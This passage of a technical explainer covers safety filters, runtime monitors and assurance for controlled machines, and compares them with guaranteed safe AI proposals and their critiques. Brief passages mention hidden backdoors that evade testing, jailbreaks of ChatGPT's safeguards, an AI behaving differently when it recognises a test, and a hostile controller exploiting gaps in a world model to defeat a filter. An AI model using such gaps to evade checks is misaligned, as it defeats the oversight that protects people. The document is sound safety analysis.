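The expanded tube prevents most of the collisions, but the paper includes a proof that it prevents all of them. The proof correctly shows that the filter always takes over before the robot enters the original tube. It then uses the older theorem to conclude that the fallback keeps the robot out afterward. But that theorem assumes the fallback can change at every instant, and here each fallback command also stays fixed for a whole sampling period. In 0.4 seconds, a fixed command can turn the robot by 17 degrees. After the simulations, Borquez acknowledges that the method provides no guarantee and gives this mismatch as the reason.

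Errors in V may also have contributed to the collisions. With the expanded tube, the typical collision took the robot between 6 and 16 mm into an obstacle, which is less than the 20 mm between grid points. The simulations do not separate the two causes. Surprisingly, more runs were safe at longer sampling periods. Borquez suggests that this is because the expansion allows for a hostile controller, while the real one was only careless, so a longer period left more margin.

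For the car and the wall, the expansion is enough, because full braking is right at every moment and holding it does no harm. A machine that has to steer needs a stronger condition, and *Applied Safety Critical Control* (Gurriet, 2020) derives one that also covers the delay. The computer reads the state every Δt seconds, and each command takes effect a fraction α of a period after the reading. A command therefore stays in force until (1 + α)Δt seconds after the reading it was based on. The condition requires the command to be safe at every state the machine could reach in that time from any state that fits the reading. This puts the maximum and minimum in the right order, because a single command has to be safe for all of those states.

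If the car takes readings every 0.1 seconds and each command takes a full period to act, the filter has to look 0.2 seconds ahead. With the same throttle and disturbance as before, it must order braking 47.3 m from the wall. A slower computer makes the set of reachable states larger, so fewer commands are safe in all of those states, and there may be none. An engineer therefore has to find a region where such a command always exists, which is smaller than the region V describes.

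Gurriet treats inaccurate actuators the same way, requiring safety for every input within a known distance of the command. For the car, this has the same effect as a disturbance bound wide enough to cover weak brakes.

The model should include limits on how fast an actuator can move, as well as the brake lag described earlier. The racing-car filter that Dallas and colleagues tested includes these limits. Its calculation takes about 3 milliseconds, during which a car at 13.5 m/s travels 4 cm. On a closed course, the filter slowed the car before the bends and kept it on the track when the driver steered too little. For this car, errors in the learned V are probably a greater concern than the computing time.

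## How the assumptions combine into one guarantee

Each braking calculation so far broke one assumption and kept the others true. A real car can have weak brakes, a poor sensor and a slow computer at once. Suppose that during a stop from 20 m/s, the disturbance reaches 2 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s², and the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 m. The override also starts 0.1 seconds late, with the car keeping its speed during the delay, and the computed V is 1 m too high.

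| Error | Extra distance needed | Impact speed if this is the only error |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of 2 m/s² | 10 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Distance over-read by 2 m | 2 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 2 m | 4.5 m/s |
| V too high by 1 m | 1 m | 3.2 m/s |
| All four | 15 m | 11.0 m/s |

To allow for all four, the filter has to brake at 55 m instead of 40 m. The original filter does not trigger the brakes until the distance reading falls to 39 m, because its V is too high. The wall is then actually 37 m away, and 35 m away when the brakes come on. The car slows at 4 m/s² and hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 35) = 11 m/s.

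An engineer who tests one error at a time can miss a crash that happens only when errors combine. A buffer of 12 m is enough for any single error in the table, so the car would pass all four tests. With all four errors at once, it would start to brake 47 m from the wall and hit it at 4.9 m/s.

The sum of separate allowances can also be too small, because errors interact. If the throttle accelerates the car at 3 m/s² during the delay, the delay on its own adds 3.6 m, and the four allowances sum to 16.6 m. But the car now starts braking at 20.5 m/s, with the weaker deceleration, and the filter has to act at 57.6 m, 1 m more than the sum allows. It's safer to compute the effect of all the errors together.

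### What each kind of guarantee covers

In the braking example, every error has a hard limit, but evidence about real components often takes other forms. One team may have a hard limit on the brake error, another a probability for the sensor error, and a third a set of random tests of V.

| Kind of guarantee | Example | What it ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | The machine never enters the failure set | Every permitted disturbance, at every instant |
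| Trajectory probability | At least 95% of runs have no failure from start to finish | Whole runs |
| Pointwise probability | At any chosen instant, at least 98.9% of runs are outside the failure set | Runs, at one instant at a time |
| Sampled | With 99.9% confidence, an error bound holds for at least 99% of cases | Cases from the test distribution, and the possible sets of tests |

The two probabilities differ only in where "every t" stands:

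pointwise: for every t, P(safe at t) ≥ 1 − δ

trajectory: P(safe at every t) ≥ 1 − δ

A worst-case guarantee implies a trajectory guarantee with δ = 0, and a trajectory guarantee implies a pointwise one. The reverse implications don't hold, so a guarantee that depends on several assumptions is only as strong as the weakest kind that any of them supports. Paudel and Borquez, for example, treat the wind as a worst-case adversary and the estimation error as random. Their overall guarantee is pointwise because their treatment of the error supports nothing stronger, however rigorously they handle the wind.

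A sampled guarantee about states is weaker still, because it doesn't cover runs. If the same filter takes V from a network that engineers have checked only on random states, nothing guarantees that the fallback keeps the estimate outside the enlarged failure set. The 98.9% then applies only while the estimate happens to stay outside that set.

The product of the figures in the table's last two rows, 0.989 × 0.99 × 0.999 = 97.8%, is not the probability of anything, because the figures are shares of different things. The first is a share of runs at one instant, the second a share of test cases, and the third a share of the test sets that the engineers might have drawn.

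A sampled guarantee is more useful when each test is a whole run, as in Jahanshahi and Chen's calibration, because engineers can then combine it with other statements about runs. With 688 such runs, the chance that the next run's error exceeds the largest recorded error is at most 1 in 689, since each of the 689 runs is equally likely to have the largest error.

### Adding up the risks

To combine assumptions, an engineer first has to express each risk in the same unit, such as the probability that the assumption fails at any time during a trip. The risks can then be added. This is the union bound:

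P(at least one assumption fails) ≤ P(first fails) + P(second fails) + …

If each of four assumptions fails on at most 1% of trips, then at most 4% of trips involve a failed assumption. All four hold on the other trips, so if they cover everything the theorem needs, the car is safe on at least 96% of trips.

The bound doesn't assume that the failures are independent. If they are, all four assumptions hold on 0.99⁴ = 96.06% of trips, so proving independence would barely raise the bound. If all four always fail on the same trips, they all hold on 99% of trips. The true share of safe trips can be higher than any of these figures, since a car doesn't always crash when an assumption fails.

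Adding pointwise risks in the same way can give a useless bound. A risk of 1.1% at each of 100 instants adds up to 110%, and no probability can exceed 100% anyway. The true share of runs with a collision could be anywhere from 1.1%, if the same runs are in collision at every instant, to 100%, if different runs collide at different instants.

A smaller pointwise risk would lower the total. By the earlier formula, e^(−κ²/2), a total of 1% over 100 instants requires a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations of the position error instead of 3. But the engineer would then be relying on the Gaussian formula for errors that should occur only once in 10,000 instants, and few estimators have much data on errors that rare. The bound also doesn't cover the time between the 100 instants.

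Trips add up as well. A risk of at most 4% per trip gives a bound of 100% after 25 trips.

### When rain breaks several assumptions at once

Rain can reduce the tyres' grip, blur the camera image and scatter the radar signal at the same time. The union bound still holds because it allows for any dependence between these failures, but the 1% figures that go into it may be too low in rain.

Suppose 5% of trips are wet, and each of the four assumptions fails on 20% of wet trips and never on dry ones. Each then fails on 1% of all trips, as required, and the guarantee of 96% is correct as an average over all weather. It does not apply to wet trips alone, where the union bound only limits the risk to 80%. If the assumptions fail independently of one another in wet weather, at least one fails on 59% of wet trips.

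When failures coincide, they affect fewer trips in total, but each affected trip is worse. In the braking example, the sensor error alone causes an impact at 4.5 m/s, while all four errors together cause one at 11 m/s.

A common cause of failure does more damage where engineers rely on redundancy. Suppose two distance sensors each fail on 1% of trips. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01% of trips. If they fail only in rain, as in the example, both fail on 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2% of trips, which is twenty times as many. A driver and a filter can have the same problem, because rain can break the filter's assumptions on the same trips when the driver needs help.

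Worst-case bounds avoid this problem if each is valid in the rain, because the game already allows all the errors to reach their limits at once. An engineer who measures grip and sensor errors only on dry days doesn't have such bounds. The engineer could claim safety only for dry roads, but that requires a reliable way to detect when the road is wet.

### Watching the assumptions at run time

A monitor is software that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. How early it can raise the alarm depends on what has gone wrong, even when the proof treats different problems as the same disturbance. If a car approaches a wall on a steeper downhill slope than expected, it needs less throttle to hold its speed, so a monitor can detect the slope well before the filter has to act. Weak brakes may show only when the car brakes hard. If the car is then 40 m from the wall and needs 50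 m to stop, the warning comes too late.

With all four errors from the braking example, the alarm would have to come 15 m, or 0.75 seconds at 20 m/s, before the filter acts. Lightly testing the brakes earlier could reveal a failed brake circuit, but probably not pads that fade during a hard stop.

An early warning is useful only if the response to it is sound. When confidence in the model falls, the quadrotor filter built by Fisac and colleagues imposes the safe action it has computed. That action comes from the same analysis that is now in doubt, so it helps only where enough of the analysis is still correct.

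Many assumptions are also impossible to observe directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, handle these with probabilities. They first prove the system safe under explicit assumptions joined by a logical formula, such as "A and B". They then build a monitor for each assumption, which uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. A composition function combines these estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies. They tested the method on the mountain car, a standard control problem, and on an underwater vehicle. They report that the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

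The choice of composition function matters. If four monitors report 99%, 99%, 99% and 10% for assumptions that must all hold, their average is 77%, although the chance that all four hold cannot exceed 10%. The product is more sensible, at just under 10%, but it can also be too high. For four monitors at 90% it gives 66%, while the true figure is 60% if the failures never coincide. Ruchkin and colleagues have so far treated the assumptions as conditionally independent. They prove limits on calibration error for both functions, but on overconfidence only for the product.

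They also require a monitored assumption to be relevant to safety and reasonably broad. If engineers proved a system safe only for zero measurement noise, its monitor would raise the alarm almost constantly.

False alarms can also undermine the guarantee. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks does so every 100 seconds on average. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) discuss the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives. They report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. It would then have no authority to override anyone, so an overly sensitive monitor can break the fifth condition of the theorem.

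The same system shows how hard it is to choose a response once a monitor finds a fault. Its requirements forbid an automatic recovery if a subsystem that supports it has failed, because faulty navigation data, for example, could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The system then relies on the pilot, who is assumed to be able to fly. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. If a monitor had found a navigation fault at that moment, the requirements would have kept the system from acting while the pilot was unconscious.

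### What engineers record and what an auditor should ask

Runtime assurance is the engineering practice of putting a filter, with its monitors and fallback, around a controller that nobody can fully verify. Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system works as intended. Much of the work is writing down what each part needs from the others.

One way to do this is with an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component guarantees about its output if its input meets certain assumptions. Each component's guarantee then becomes the next component's assumption. For the car, the sensor's contract might guarantee a distance error of at most 2 m on dry roads, and the filter's contract would assume the same limit.

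Contracts expose mismatches between kinds of guarantee. If the sensor team guarantees that 99% of readings are within 2 m and the filter team assumes that every reading is, the guarantee doesn't satisfy the assumption, even though both specify 2 m.

Two contracts can also each be correct but conflict when combined. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one filter against hitting the ground and another against crossing a geofence, a virtual boundary around its permitted airspace. If both dangers are imminent, a system that deals with the more critical one first may avoid the ground but cross the boundary. An integrated filter could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes an architecture with several such recovery functions.

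The record should also include operating conditions. The F-16 system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Its terrain data must be accurate enough for safe operation, since a hill missing from the data would also be missing from the failure set. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, an order that Hobbs and colleagues consider critical to the system's acceptance. An auditor who read only the collision requirement would misjudge when the protection applies.

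Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, give a good example of stating assumptions beside the algorithm. Their filter keeps a spacecraft pointing within a permitted angle even if the person steering it makes mistakes. It assumes that disturbance torques stay within a known range, that engineers have verified a backup controller and a small safe region in advance, and that computing time is negligible. To support the last assumption, they measured the filter on their laboratory platform, where it takes about 1 millisecond and the controller updates about ten times a second. An auditor should still ask for the longest recorded time, because a typical time doesn't support a worst-case claim.

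The same approach works for all six conditions of the reachability theorem.

| Condition | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|
| The model contains the real system | The speeds, loads, temperatures and surfaces in the tests, and the variables that the model leaves out |
| Disturbances stay within D | The source of the bound: a physical limit, an expert's judgement or the largest value so far |
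| The filter knows the state | The kind of guarantee on the error, and whether the calibration runs used this same filter |
| V never errs on the unsafe side | A proof for every state, or the unchecked share and where it lies |
| The override acts in time | The longest delay under full computing load, the weakest actuator response, and a list of who can switch the filter off |
| The failure set captures the harm | The people who chose it, and the harms they left out |

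For each row, the auditor should also ask which monitor would detect a failure, how long detection takes, and what the fallback assumes. Finally, the auditor should look for causes that appear in several rows, such as rain.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much risk people will accept. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers in commercial aviation have to address any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours. For four assumptions to meet that figure together by the union bound, each may fail at most once in four billion hours. Testing alone can't show this, because even the total of one in a billion would require about three billion hours without a failure for 95% confidence, or more than 300 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft.

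Engineers therefore try to make the filter simple enough to verify by other means. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", since a second filter to check the first would need a third. Advocates of the Simplex architecture, which switches between an ordinary controller and a backup, propose simple switching logic and recovery manoeuvres planned in advance. The F-16 system uses a single manoeuvre, in which it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Using one manoeuvre leaves less to verify, but engineers still need evidence for every assumption about the aircraft, its sensors and the terrain.

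## The filter compared with guaranteed safe AI proposals

A safety filter protects one machine from one kind of failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar guarantees for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper uses "guaranteed safe AI" to mean a family of engineering strategies that share three components.

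### The definition and its three components

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows how well the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. A system counts as guaranteed safe if these components give it a quantitative safety guarantee and meet three criteria:

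1. The specification encodes the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a proof, a bound on a probability, or an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes exact only with unlimited computing time.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

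To over-approximate is to allow for at least everything that can happen. For example, a disturbance bound of 1 m/s² over-approximates the disturbance from slope and wind on a road where it never exceeds 0.8 m/s².

An appendix states the definition in symbols. A policy π chooses each action from the observations and actions so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because some uncertainties can't be assigned a justifiable probability. The specification ψ(π, m) is a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range.

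Dalrymple and colleagues rank the strategies for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models audited by experts; 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
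| Specification | 0: none | 1: human judges' intuitions; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: none | 2: standard tests; 4: automated red-teaming; 8: testing with a known share left uncovered; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: a proof short enough for people to check |

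The car-and-wall example reaches level 10 for the verifier, since the proof takes a few lines of algebra, but only level 3 for the specification. The world model is harder to place. The paper puts hand-made models at level 4 or 5, but level 3 fits better here because nobody has derived the braking figure of 6 m/s² from the laws of physics.

The paper counts verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 8 can be too weak for a safety filter. The tests of ConDR's learned value functions come close to that level, but the 1% of states they leave unchecked could include much of the boundary where the filter has to act.

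### The case against relying on tests

Developers mostly check advanced AI models by testing them and by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues value both for finding faults, but argue that neither can give high assurance, because testing can miss faults, including deliberately hidden backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without their triggers. They cite ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

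They also give the favourable example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This estimate is a little generous, since 95% confidence would take about three million miles, by the same arithmetic as for the flight hours. A larger problem is that the result applies only to similar conditions. For instance, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

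An advanced AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal this. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a model that lets engineers derive what the system would do in untested situations. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

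### Two related programmes

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had published a more ambitious version in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would build up from simple sensors, actuators and chips, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. The proposal starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips they run on. These proofs would support the filter's conditions 3 and 5, which concern the state estimate and the override. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks, or important parts of them, with ordinary software that engineers can verify, whereas a safety filter leaves the network in place.

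The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. The original 2024 plan was to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". Nine UK teams received funding to work on applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

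The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without the programme's help. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that the £18 million set aside for this work went to mathematical tools instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

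By late 2026, the programme had two parts, tools and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight cybersecurity projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but is letting the first-round projects finish. It is also inviting further cybersecurity proposals, in which a separate team will attack each verified system. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

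With the move to cybersecurity, most of the new work no longer concerns machines like the braking car, but the logic is similar. A security proof relies on a threat model, a list of what an attacker can do, which corresponds to the disturbance bound D. The proof doesn't cover attacks outside the list, just as the filter's guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside D. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, and describes one possible design that is very close to a safety filter, in which engineers certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

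### Matching the parts

A filter with perfect sensors matches the 2024 definition exactly. If time is divided into short steps, the world model m(x, u) is the set of states that the car can reach in one step as d ranges over D. The specification ψ is 1 if no permitted sequence of disturbances takes the car into the failure set, and 0 otherwise. The verifier is the procedure that solves the reachability equation and checks the solution. If it finds a subsolution that is positive at the starting state, it returns 1. If the subsolution is zero or negative there, it returns the whole interval from 0 to 1, because a subsolution can be pessimistic and the car may still be safe.

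The programme's theory projects have the same structure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* asks these teams for languages in which people and AI systems can write world models that soundly over-approximate reality, and for certificates that a controller combined with such a model meets its specification. The value function V is such a certificate.

The formal definition has no separate component for state estimation. The sensor belongs to the world model, which produces the observations, and the estimator belongs to the policy, which uses them. A filter that treats its estimate as exact therefore has a world model in which every observation equals the true state. If a speedometer reads 19 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s, that world model is false, even if its equations for the brakes are perfect.

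Execution is also easy to overlook, because the formal definition treats a policy as a mathematical function, which has no delay between input and output. If the filter needs 0.1 seconds to act, the engineer has to include that delay in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to cover hardware and allow for limited computing resources, and their self-driving example includes the vehicle's other components in the world model. But an auditor could still approve a model, a specification and a proof without asking how old the sensor reading is when the brakes respond. Listing estimation and timing as separate conditions makes this oversight less likely.

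The definition is also looser than the filter's theorem in two ways. It accepts asymptotic guarantees, even though a solver that converges to the correct V can still overestimate it on the grid in use. It also requires over-approximation only "if feasible", while the theorem always requires the model to contain the real system.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using probabilities to handle doubts about the world model. They say that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 37% for ε = 1% and 100 steps. The formula is right if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If ε is only a pointwise figure, the overall share of runs with an error at that step, then an ε of 1% over 100 steps gives no guarantee about a whole run.

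### Certifying the override

In a car with a filter, the policy π is the ordinary controller and the filter together. The proof covers this combination for every possible ordinary controller, so it establishes nothing about the controller itself. The 2024 proposal allows such a proof, since it permits AI systems that nobody can interpret and verification at run time as well as in advance.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, once good specifications and verification methods exist, developers could verify each new AI system with little effort. A filter reduces the work further, because a new controller behind the same V needs no new proof as long as the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

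A filter can guarantee only what its override can enforce. In the paper's self-driving example, the car must follow a rulebook in specified scenarios, including rules about how well it does its job. Outside those scenarios, a backup system maintains a smaller set of core safety rules. A reachability filter could enforce those core rules but not the rest. The household robot in another of the paper's examples could avoid every collision and still bring someone the wrong medicine.

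An override also needs a safe action to switch to. A DNA synthesiser that checks each order for dangerous sequences can refuse to print, and refusing is nearly always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so they recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

The guaranteed safe AI proposals also include approving an AI system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode if nobody renews the approval. This makes verification easier, but the proof has to include the switch to the safe mode. Otherwise the time can run out when no safe option is left, as it did for the car with a two-second value function.

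### Someone has to choose the failure set

The filter that Sahin and colleagues tested on a real car certifies only that the car's centre of gravity stays in its corridor, not that the whole car stays inside or that it stays upright.

Suppose the car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with its centre of gravity in the middle. If it drives parallel to the edge with its centre of gravity 0.5 m inside, its side is 0.4 m outside. If it slides at 30 degrees to the edge, its nearest corner is 1.9 m closer to the edge than its centre of gravity. To cover the whole car at any angle, an engineer could move each edge of the corridor inward by 2.4 m. That would be simple and safe, but a lane 4.8 m wide or less would leave no permitted position for the centre of gravity.

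Narrowing the corridor is not enough to account for rollover. On a flat road, a car starts to tip when its sideways acceleration, as a multiple of gravity, exceeds half the distance between its left and right wheels divided by the height of its centre of gravity. A car with wheels 1.6 m apart and a centre of gravity 0.5 m high would tip at 1.6 times gravity, but tyres with a grip of 0.92 would slide well before that. In a loaded van with its centre of gravity at 0.95 m, tipping starts at 0.84 times gravity, before the tyres slide. Leaving rollover out of the failure set would therefore do little harm for the car but could be fatal in the van.

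A gap in the specification matters more when someone optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. If engineers trained a racing controller for fast laps behind this filter, training would favour routes that put two wheels outside the corridor, because the filter allows them.

The first criterion, collective deliberation, would help only if the people deliberating understood such details. Before accepting "the car stays on the track", they would have to ask which part of the car must stay on it. Ammann's thesis includes research on how groups can agree on acceptable risks, and on tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. For this filter, a drawing of the car with two wheels on the grass might be enough to show what the specification allows.

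### From failure sets to harm

For more general AI systems, Dalrymple and colleagues consider specifications such as "never cause harm to a person". They offer a definition of harm, developed from earlier work on causation, as a starting point. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default utility, which represents what is normal there. An action causes harm if two things are true:

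- the outcome is worse than the default, and
- some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the car brakes fully to avoid the wall and the lorry behind hits it, giving the passenger a sore neck. Let this outcome have a utility of 0.7 and hitting the wall a utility of 0.1, with a default utility of 1. If the only alternative was not to brake, braking caused no harm. But if the car could have braked gently a second earlier and avoided both collisions, braking late caused harm. If the default is 0.6, because small collisions are normal in this traffic, there is no harm in either case. Whether the car caused harm therefore depends on the default and on which alternatives the model includes.

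A failure set can't express this definition directly. Two cars can have the same distance and speed although only one of them had a better option a second ago, so a margin l(x) that depends only on the present state has the same value for both. An engineer could add a second, imaginary car that took the alternative, and compare the two. Adding just one alternative this way raises the number of state variables from two to four and, at 81 points per axis, the grid from 6,561 cells to about 43 million.

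Ammann's thesis mentions a different comparison, which limits how likely a harmful outcome can be relative to doing nothing. This works for a machine that can safely stay idle. For the car, doing nothing might mean holding its speed, which makes a collision certain. No action can make a collision more likely than that, so a filter that never brakes would satisfy the specification.

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise. This helps where the harm is physical and easy to locate, but not with a chatbot's advice, where the paper notes that people can disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

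### Modelling every relevant effect

The third criterion covers only effects relevant to the specification, so a narrow specification makes it easier to meet. For the car and the wall, the relevant effects are those that change the distance or the speed. An engineer therefore needs evidence that D covers the brakes, slopes and winds, but can leave out the lorry behind.

If the specification also forbids a rear collision, the model needs the lorry's distance, speed and braking strength, and its driver's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, which means proving safety for every behaviour in an allowed set. Suppose the lorry is also travelling at 20 m/s, and its driver reacts within 1 second and then slows it at 4 m/s² or more. The lorry needs up to 70 m to stop. With a helpful disturbance, the car can slow at 7 m/s² and stop in 28.6 m, so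 the lorry has to be at least 41.4 m behind when the car starts braking fully.

If the car instead brakes at a constant 3 m/s², a gap of just over 6 m is enough, but it has to start braking 66.7 m from the wall. Meeting the criterion for both collisions therefore changes how the filter brakes as well as when. In heavy traffic there may be no safe action, and people would have to decide which collision is worse.

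A power grid is much harder. A simplified grid might have spinning generators that store 120 gigajoules at 50 hertz, and equipment that starts to cut off customers at 49 hertz. The stored energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, so the fall to 49 hertz releases 4.75 gigajoules. If a power station supplying 1.5 gigawatts fails, the controller has 3.2 seconds to replace that power. If its batteries can supply at most 2 gigawatts, it cannot make up for a loss larger than that.

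The bound D has to cover every event that could remove power in those few seconds, including a cyberattack or a faulty update that switches off thousands of home batteries at once. All the power stations could fail together, but a bound that covered this would leave no safe states. Engineers therefore have to exclude some combinations of failures as too unlikely, which requires evidence about common causes of failure. A real grid also has voltages and line loads at many locations, and engineers have to decide in the specification whether cutting off one district to save the others counts as failure.

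Ammann acknowledges that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. The thesis suggests using AI to find certificates that are hard to discover but much easier to check. For learned value functions, checking has also taken a lot of computation, even for the tiny network that Solanki and colleagues verified.

A general assistant acts mostly through what people do with its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that ruling out harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. Suppose someone asks for the usual dose of a medicine and the assistant answers correctly. The person might still take ten times that amount or give it to a small child. If the world model allows every reaction, no answer about medicine counts as safe. If it excludes the unlikely ones, someone has to justify the exclusion without a physical limit to rely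 on, such as the strength of a lorry's brakes. Refusing to answer isn't a reliable fallback, because the person may guess the dose.

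## Objections to guaranteed safe AI and what the filter shows about them

The case for guaranteed safe AI is an argument with four premises:

1. Engineers can build a world model that allows for everything relevant to safety.
2. They can state mathematically what counts as harm.
3. They can find a proof that the AI system meets this specification in the model.
4. The guarantee holds once the system is in use, and the system still works well enough to be worth using.

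*In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that the approach deserves serious investment even though it may fail and would leave some risks untouched. It doesn't claim that all four hold for every AI system. Ammann considers *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that formal verification, meaning proof that a system obeys a specification, will not soon give strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most, such as engineered viruses and disinformation. This addresses a different claim from Ammann's, so both could be right.

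Safety filters make it easier to judge each premise separately, because engineers have built working versions of every part for a narrow purpose and measured what happens when an assumption is false.

### Whether a model can contain the real world

Dickson starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not show that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Even with perfect software, then, around 40% of missions would still fail.

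Dickson thinks models of the threats he cares about most are out of reach. To predict what a new virus does to a person, he argues, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to get. A map of one millionth of a human brain, made by scientists at Google, took up 1.4 petabytes.

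Ammann answers that this would matter only if the model had to be exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but three extra springs in the simulation represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has proved a limit on the error of those springs, but a monitor could compare the model with the real ball and switch to a backup controller when the two don't match.

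The braking filter supports Ammann's answer on this point. It needs only the initial distance and speed, and neither has to be exact. If the speed reading may be 1 m/s too low, the filter must allow about 4 m of extra braking distance at 20 m/s. So Dickson asks too much when he requires complete data about the initial state.

Dickson's first point still holds, because the braking figure of 6 m/s² comes from measurements, and no finite set of tests shows that the brakes will always deliver it. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both papers that Dickson criticises, replied in a comment on Dickson's post that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Another commenter objected that engineers rarely build up from that theory and instead use approximations specific to each application, filling the gaps with measurements. The dispute hardly matters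 for the car, because even with a perfect theory of friction, an engineer would not know how worn the brake pads are.

The objection becomes stronger if the AI system looks for gaps in the model. The filter's theorem covers every command that the ordinary controller could send, but only the effects that the model includes. Suppose the model leaves out brake temperature. Far from any wall, a hostile controller could apply the throttle and brakes together for several kilometres. V would stay high, so the filter would not act. If the hot brakes then deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6 and the road slopes downhill, the car slows at only 4 m/s² and hits the wall at 8.9 m/s. An ordinary driver would rarely heat the brakes like this by accident, so years of normal driving might never reveal the gap. Ammann limits the proposal to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles, but such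 a system could still overheat the brakes using known physics.

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a sceptic argued that the world model must be nearly as clever as the AI system. No matter how cautious it is, a model that can't tell harmless code from code that exploits an unknown flaw would have to block all code. A defender replied that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand a given earthquake without modelling the Earth's climate. The sceptic answered that almost anything in the world can affect those few variables.

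The filter shows that the defender can be right, because V doesn't predict what the ordinary controller will do, and a simple formula can still protect a car from a very clever controller. But a car's controller can affect the distance to the wall in only a few ways, and an engineer can list them. We can't learn from the filter whether anyone could make such a list for a program that writes code.

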